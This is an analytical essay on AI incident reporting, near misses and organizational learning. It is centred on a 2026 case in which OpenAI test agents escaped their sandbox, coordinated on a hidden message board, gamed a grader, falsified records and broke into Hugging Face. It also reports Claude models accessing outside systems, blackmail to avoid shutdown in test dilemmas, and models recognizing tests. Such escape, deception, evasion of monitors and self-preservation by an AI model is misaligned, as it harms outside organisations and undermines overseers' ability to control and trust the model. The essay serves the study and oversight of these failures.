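The European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents use broader language, generally defining incidents by their "actual or potential negative consequences" (quoted in PYMNTS). But Sidhu and colleagues read the Act itself as mainly covering harm that has already happened. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the Act applies to systems a company uses only internally, but that nobody has worked out in detail what it requires when such a system is running.

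No federal rule in the United States requires companies to report incidents or disclose the models they use internally, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS. An executive order set up a voluntary framework, which IAPS wants the government to apply from the moment a company starts using a model internally. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would send reports to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Congress has not passed it. If it did, either state could accept compliance with the federal rules in place of its own, provided the federal rules were at least roughly as strict.

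### A break-in that California did not count

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was injured. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency services official, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

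Arnold and Llerena had already examined the fourth category and thought it unclear whether it applied. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unknown whether they had tried to hide this. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet.

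A developer has to judge whether a failure involved deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report the failure. Those are often the questions an investigation would answer. Aviation avoids this problem by asking pilots what happened and leaving analysts to decide what it means.

In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, defends it as "meaningful and impactful" but says the work isn't finished. OpenAI has since called for strengthening the law.

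A second incident suggests that the definition matters in practice. In May, agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. California's law did not cover this, according to Mission Local, but The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* states that OpenAI reported it under the EU's incident reporting requirement.

### METR's list of incidents

METR's public list of AI agent incidents partly fills the gap left by these laws. METR first published its 44 cases in May 2026, as part of a wider report on risks from AI agents. The list left out misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

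METR included 18 of the more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests, along with 24 incidents from public documents. It had an AI agent search those documents and included every case described in enough detail. Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment supplied the last two incidents anonymously. Two incidents are too few to prove much, but they suggest that companies will sometimes share in confidence what they won't publish.

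Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases because it publishes more, so the difference doesn't show that its models behave worse. A company might still prefer to publish less to avoid giving that impression.

METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence might never appear among METR's cases. By October, METR's *Updates* was warning that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and recommending that companies protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

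### METR's proposal for independent investigation

A list can record what an agent did without explaining why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action is not enough to establish misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason. It says researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found such reasons. Without an investigation, a company could dismiss a real warning or spend months responding to a misunderstanding.

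The causes of a failure may not be obvious even to the developer. In April 2025 an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recount that OpenAI suspected several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Voluntary incident databases usually lack the most useful evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning, because it may be sensitive.

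On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first determine which models and safeguards were involved and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also examine whether the agent deceived anyone or colluded with other copies, and whether it might have done something worse under other conditions. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

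METR asked for access that would let investigators run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also have parts of the training data removed to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

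Investigators can put the same AI model back in the same situation hundreds of times, which would be impossible after an air crash. These repeated trials would resolve some of the ambiguity that Sagan found in near accidents, but they would be less informative if the model recognized that it was being tested.

However, METR has no legal power to demand any of this access. The scope of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, did not include OpenAI's own investigation process. An investigator who needs a company's permission will find it hard to examine the decisions that the company's managers least want to discuss.

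### Objections to wider mandatory reporting

If developers had to report every time an agent overstepped its instructions, officials could not read all the reports. If agents performed 100 million tasks a month and overstepped in one of every 10,000, developers would file 10,000 reports a month, most of them trivial. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

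Arnold and Llerena argue that companies can report many types of events without reporting all of them urgently. A company could send a brief notice of a serious event while still dealing with it, and summarize less serious events every few months. Regulators could stop asking about a type of event once they understood it well. This seems a good way to handle the volume of reports, provided the regulator has enough technical staff to recognize an important case among the routine ones.

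A collection of reports about unrepaired security weaknesses is harder to protect because it would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Attackers also target outside bodies. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

California and New York deal with this by exempting reports from public records laws and publishing only combined, anonymous information once a year. But that may leave other developers with too little detail to fix the same fault. Regulators could instead send affected companies a prompt technical warning and publish a fuller account after the fault is fixed.

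Wider reporting duties could also lead companies to look less hard for failures. A company that must report only what its own risk assessments reveal can avoid reporting by making them less thorough. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for assessments, and let companies combine and anonymize some reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem.

AI incident reports will be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify the company. New York's office must also consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue companies under the same law. In this respect, the arrangement is more like the FAA's 1975 programme than the version NASA took over.

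Like pilots, employees of AI companies may see failures that their managers would rather not report. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection. A confidential reporting channel run by a body with no power to punish could supplement the companies' mandatory reports, much as NASA's aviation reporting system supplements accident investigation.

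### How to tell whether near misses are being captured

Regulators would learn little from the number of reports, because a company could meet every deadline and still leave out its most informative failures. Regulators need an independent way to find near misses, so that they can check how many the companies reported.

Suppose a regulator receives 60 reports of near misses in a year. Auditors separately search a random sample of the companies' logs and find 40 near misses, 10 of which had been reported. This suggests that about a quarter of all near misses were reported, for a total of about 240 (60 × 40/10). The true total could be higher if obvious events were more likely both to be reported and to be noticed by auditors.

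Auditors could also stage incidents. METR did something similar when its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found several new ones. A fuller test would follow each staged incident from the first alert to the report a regulator would receive, and record any point where it was lost. It should include incidents that only a person would notice, since Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

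California is due to begin publishing annual summaries of incidents in 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. If the first summary lists no incidents for 2026, that will be evidence that the law fails to capture near misses, even if every company complied.

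## A test in 2026: the warnings before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. The damage was limited and both companies could investigate it, so this was the kind of failure that trial-and-error learning depends on. OpenAI's staff had also seen several precursors in the weeks before, so the incident shows how one AI developer responded to warnings before any harm was done, and what it did afterwards.

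On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for what its staff saw and decided. The last column of the table below compares each event with the steps of learning: notice a failure, report it, find its cause, change practice and remember the change.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw and did | Which steps worked |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Noticing worked, but OpenAI describes no change in practice |
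| 27 June | Responders traced an alarm to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Noticing and tracing worked, but practice did not change |
| 4–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They rebuilt it and closed the route the agents had used | Practice changed, but staff had found only part of the cause |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | What responders had learned in June had not reached the leaders in charge of incident response |
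| 8–13 July | Agents got out by another route and broke into Hugging Face | Noticing failed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | News of the failure arrived, but nobody connected it with OpenAI's models |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led staff to stop the tests and link them to the break-in | Staff found the cause |

### May and June: noticing without stopping

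During training in May, OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks they could not finish, because a file was missing or they had no internet access. One agent left a note in a software store that many agents shared, asking for a file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around that time, but the route stayed open.

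Waiting made the danger worse. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. He reports that the company began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June with access to the same store. That model later did most of the damage. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced it. Unlike the fault in NASA's O-rings, which did not grow worse while managers decided what to do, a model's ability to escape can improve while its developers leave a gap open.

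On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They could see that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop.

OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps people expect a hacking test to set off security alarms, so a real breach could easily have looked like part of the test. The reverse happened at NORAD in 1979, when test data looked like a real attack. OpenAI has since promised to make clear who may halt an experiment, so it is also possible that nobody on call felt entitled to halt this one.

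Pausing would probably have been a cheap precaution. If a pause cost $50,000 and a break-in at another company cost $50 million, pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeded one in 1,000. Staff had some reason to think a break-in was possible. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

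### July: a quick repair of the wrong thing

OpenAI finally responded vigorously after the outage. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of the software store. They took it offline and had a rebuilt version running within six hours of opening a security incident. The next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software, so that other users could benefit.

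The repair closed the old route, and the agents' first few attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt store failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were online again by a different route. Perrow's theory would predict that closing one route would leave others open.

Staff also had not removed the agents' reasons for escaping. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Removing the impossible tasks might have done more to prevent escapes than closing a single route, although agents could have met similar obstacles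 elsewhere.

Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company therefore had the information it needed before it restarted the tests, but it had not reached those leaders. The FAA had the same problem with pilots' reports about Boeing 757s.

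Hugging Face noticed the break-in while it was happening, but OpenAI did not. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On 19 July, separate activity inside OpenAI's own network set off the alarm that alerted the company. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

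On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, so the companies realized they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI might eventually have made the connection without the earlier announcement, but a victim with weaker security might not have known anything was wrong.

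### Warnings from employees

Two employees had warned OpenAI's leaders months before the incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes emails in which they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that some internal concerns about security dated from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

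OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times's reporting.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX they draw four mechanisms:

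- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto those who urge caution.
- Past success gives false assurance.
- The division of labour keeps information from people who could act on it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

The Hugging Face incident, which the paper mentions, clearly fits two of these mechanisms. The executives' reply to the two employees shows pressure to produce, and the message board is an example of structural secrecy because responders knew about it and leaders did not.

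The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Nobody has shown that staff let the June test continue because earlier escapes had done no harm, and the six weeks from May to July were short compared with the years NASA took to accept O-ring damage. Turner's theory, in which different people hold different pieces of the evidence, fits the known facts at least as well. If Turner's explanation is right, OpenAI mainly needed better ways to combine information. More information would have helped less if staff had come to accept escapes as normal.

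Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing. That alone would have done little for the two employees, who had already written to top executives and received a reply. The paper also proposes a safety team that can delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, which might have helped more. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure.

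### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reacted strongly once it knew what had happened. It blocked ExploitGym from running and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models that was mainly responsible. Two days later it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. Staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. The company also tightened the isolation of its research systems and delayed its next major model.

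The most relevant reforms concern how OpenAI raises alarms and responds to them. It already used software to look for misbehaviour in its models' written reasoning and actions, but mostly when its staff were using models to write code. It is extending this monitoring to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If the people on duty cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

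Under that rule, the test on 27 June should have stopped unless someone could show that it was safe. Boisjoly complained that before Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These rules also address the decision of 7 July, provided that the people who approve a restart see what responders have found.

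OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and it does not say how many false alarms the system would raise. Staff who are paged hundreds of times a week may learn to dismiss the alerts.

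An earlier alarm also would not have been enough by itself. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff let the test continue. The new system's value therefore depends mostly on the rule about pausing. OpenAI could show that the rule works by publishing how often staff have paused an activity for what turned out to be a false alarm. If they had never done so in a year of frequent alarms, they would probably be making the same judgement as they did in June.

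### What the outside investigators could and could not see

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, come to its offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

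OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to the test online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would deal with the first motive but not the second.

The investigation was planned for two days and lasted six only because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later wrote that on the second-to-last day they discovered the agents' elaborate efforts to falsify their own records. A two-day investigation would probably have missed these efforts.

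OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The questions did not cover the events in May, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how it handled the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they point out every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment.

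The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not rerun the event under different conditions. OpenAI said the model was not available to its own researchers either.

They did have about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, many millions of words long. To get through these in time, they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have deceived them without their noticing. Perrigo (2026) presents this as a general problem in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, since investigators of more powerful systems may have to rely on AI even more.

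The limits on the reports' scope matter most for organizational learning. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed that OpenAI's report covered so little of the company's decision making and safety culture. The outside report impressed Mowshowitz far more, but its investigators had agreed not to examine those subjects.

Neither report explains why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Legal proceedings may therefore reveal more.

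### What other developers learned

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own test records. Anthropic stopped the relevant tests on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it announced that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

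Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026), so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without noticing it. Vicarious learning worked quickly here, but it did so by prompting Anthropic to look at failures it had already had.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first scan had missed. That scan had therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents.

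Anthropic's explanation changed as well. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. After a closer study, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes the new account as contradicting the July one. If Anthropic had stopped at its first explanation, it might have fixed the connection without addressing the models' behaviour.

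Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI's. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The broader terms may be another lesson Anthropic took from OpenAI's case, though Anthropic also had more time to arrange them.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not have to escape from anything. A developer that had learned only to build stronger barriers would have missed this problem.

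Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins by their own models. Together, the cases suggest that leading developers overlooked the same problem, and that each might have found it by searching its records before an outsider was affected.

### A warning that worked, or one that came too late

Booth notes that many people called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, a failure serious enough to show a larger danger but small enough to recover from. Supporters of iterative deployment can find much encouragement in the response. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility within a day of making the connection, halted the model, published a detailed account within about five weeks and let outsiders in. Other developers checked their own systems. An industry that responds this way to every serious but recoverable failure has a way to become safer.

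But OpenAI's response had grown only as the harm grew. In May and June nothing had visibly broken, and the work continued. When an outage disrupted its own research, staff repaired the equipment. OpenAI halted the model's training and rewrote its rules on stopping tests only after its models had broken into another company. This matches the airline studies, in which near misses led to improvement only if the danger was obvious. Reforms made only after serious harm would come too late if that harm were a catastrophe.

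The two readings are compatible because one is about learning after harm and the other is about learning before it. The evidence that OpenAI failed to learn before harm is strong, but it comes from a single case that people know about because it ended badly. OpenAI has not said how many other alarms its staff received that summer, or how many tests they stopped in time. It concedes in its report, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

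Cotra doubts that developers can count on another warning this clear. The agents tried to deceive an automatic grader but made little effort to hide from people, which Cotra thinks they could easily have done if they had focused on it. Future agents might cover their tracks better, and companies might play down what they find. At the end of August, Cotra expected that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorized operation running inside an AI company. That period has not ended, and agents able to do this might not try.

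Others see the incident as a more ordinary failure. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards it mainly as a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he draws the lesson that security principles three decades old still decide how such events turn out. The critic Gary Marcus blames OpenAI's managers. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he says that the "so-called rogue agents" do what people program them to do, and that the company should replace its management.

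Sceptics are right that better isolation and management could have prevented this break-in. Their account is less convincing as a full explanation, because OpenAI's training had reinforced the behaviour and the British test involved no escape. It also isn't reassuring about organizational learning, because ordinary faults should be the easiest to learn from, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of these in May, June and early July.

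## Whether lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones, and in time

After the break-ins of summer 2026, AI developers changed their alarms, test environments and training. They designed those changes around the models that had failed, but the models that could do the most harm may not exist yet. The lessons will help with stronger models only if those models fail for similar reasons and developers finish learning the lessons before they arrive. BP's refinery at Texas City shows how a company can steadily reduce small failures while a large one becomes more likely.

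### Texas City and the falling injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery restarted a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers and injuring another 180 people.

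The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel included Nancy Leveson, a critic of both Perrow and the high-reliability theorists.

The two kinds of accident have different causes. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicles, and a company can reduce them with handrails, driving rules and protective clothing. Explosions come from corrosion, excess pressure and broken instruments, which handrails do not prevent. At Texas City, BP ordered budget cuts of 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair.

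Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 98 from falls and vehicles and two from leaks. If a safety campaign halves the injuries from falls and vehicles while poor maintenance doubles those from leaks, managers would see the total drop to 53, even though the danger of an explosion may have doubled.

The refinery also had more informative small failures. Flammable material had escaped from the same stack in eight earlier serious incidents. Three of these did not appear in any BP database, and the company investigated at most two as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over five years, the liquid had risen above the range the instrument could measure. These events shared causes with the explosion, so they could have served as a warning. But BP rewarded managers for reducing injuries, and a safety plan written eight days before the explosion noted that staff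 were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences".

The panel found similar weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links Texas City to a later fatal fire at another of the five, in Toledo, Ohio.

An AI developer can make the same mistake with any failure that is easy to count. Its models might give fewer rude answers every year, or pass a well-known safety test every time, for reasons unrelated to how they would behave with more power.

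### A fix that carried over to new situations

The best-documented evidence that a fix can carry over comes from work on blackmail by AI models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried several remedies.

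They considered three explanations. Anthropic's training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They concluded that the gap in safety training was mostly responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas gave the model control of tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AIs.

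The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three types of dilemma. They counted the training text in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaved in |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% of tests |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
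| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. The training showed a person facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice, so the model could not simply have memorized how to act in the tests. The model also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. The reasons in its advice seem to have been crucial, because the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

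In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also tried the narrower remedy on a public model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on dilemmas like those in the tests, the model almost stopped blackmailing people. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training. Like the injury rate, the blackmail rate fell while related failures continued. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

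These experiments mostly show that a fix can carry over to new situations in the same model, which is different from carrying over to a stronger model. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested that more directly. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that the methods transfer to larger models, but larger models may not differ in the ways that matter most, such as their ability to tell when someone is testing them.

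### Fixes that did not carry over

By December 2026 another team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team had shifted much of its work from long-term theory to present safety problems.

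The two findings are compatible, because some methods can carry over while many don't. It is hard for a developer to know beforehand which ones will. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found one reason for this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on earlier. A developer that repeats a successful fix on its next model may therefore get a different result if it has changed an earlier stage of training.

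The incidents of 2026 also suggest that lessons do not carry over easily. Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins partly on poor security and partly on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in the reports it publishes with new models, but its training had not removed them by the time the models reached real computers.

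Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought most current language models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Hubinger does not treat good behaviour in today's models as strong evidence about later ones.

### Models that recognize a test

Developers need tests to find out whether a fix worked, but some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with other models. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have made the newer models safer, or the models may have become better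 at recognizing a test, and the lower attack rate alone does not show which.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that realized a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and took it on purpose, apparently because they thought they were supposed to. Others treated a test as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation where their actions didn't matter. Developers would therefore sometimes be wrong if they corrected for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse outside tests.

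Learning from accidents ordinarily assumes that a repaired system that passes its tests will behave much the same in use. That assumption fails for a model that can recognize a test and has a reason to pass it, and more testing may not help.

Suppose researchers think there is an 80 per cent chance that a fix has worked and a 20 per cent chance that the model has only learned to behave well in tests. If the model can recognize every test, it will pass 1,000 of them in either case, so the estimated chance of hidden misbehaviour should stay at 20 per cent. Now suppose that one test in 100 is so realistic that the model does not recognize it as a test, and that an unrepaired model would misbehave in a tenth of those. A clean record over 1,000 tests would then lower the chance of hidden misbehaviour to about 8 per cent. If one test in ten were that realistic, the same record would lower it almost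 to zero.

Repairing a model can make the problem worse. When developers train a model against every failure they detect, the training doesn't target the failures they miss. After enough rounds, most of the model's remaining faults could be ones their tests can't find.

For now, developers can often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it suspects a test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity.

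### Telling misalignment from a mistake

Developers need to know why a failure happened to predict whether it will return in a stronger model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls finding the cause "model forensics". The paper counts a bad action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intentions, and as a mistake if the model did harm without realizing it.

The right remedy depends on why a model misbehaved. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and a more capable successor may find one.

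Investigators read the model's reasoning for possible explanations, then change one detail of the situation at a time and run it again. In one experiment the essay describes, researchers removed a sentence from the prompt that told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people fell from 86 to 18 per cent. That sentence had therefore caused much of what looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

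In another investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked the change. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, which broke its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It also never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had honestly misunderstood the task.

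The researchers then let the model choose how thoroughly others would review its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the model might have recognized the choice as a test.

A failure that does not involve scheming can still do harm, and may become more dangerous as models grow more capable. The essay's examples of behaviour with a benign explanation include an earlier Claude Mythos model that took overly aggressive actions because it was too eager to finish its users' tasks. Anthropic later named a very similar trait, the willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as a cause of real break-ins.

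Forensics also depends on conditions that developers don't always meet. They have to keep complete records and be able to recreate the situation, which is difficult if the model was using live websites. Their monitors must raise few false alarms, since each investigation takes a lot of work. More capable models will probably be better at choosing harmful actions that have an innocent explanation. According to the essay, forensics will probably remain useful for powerful AI systems but not for superintelligence.

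### How long a lesson takes

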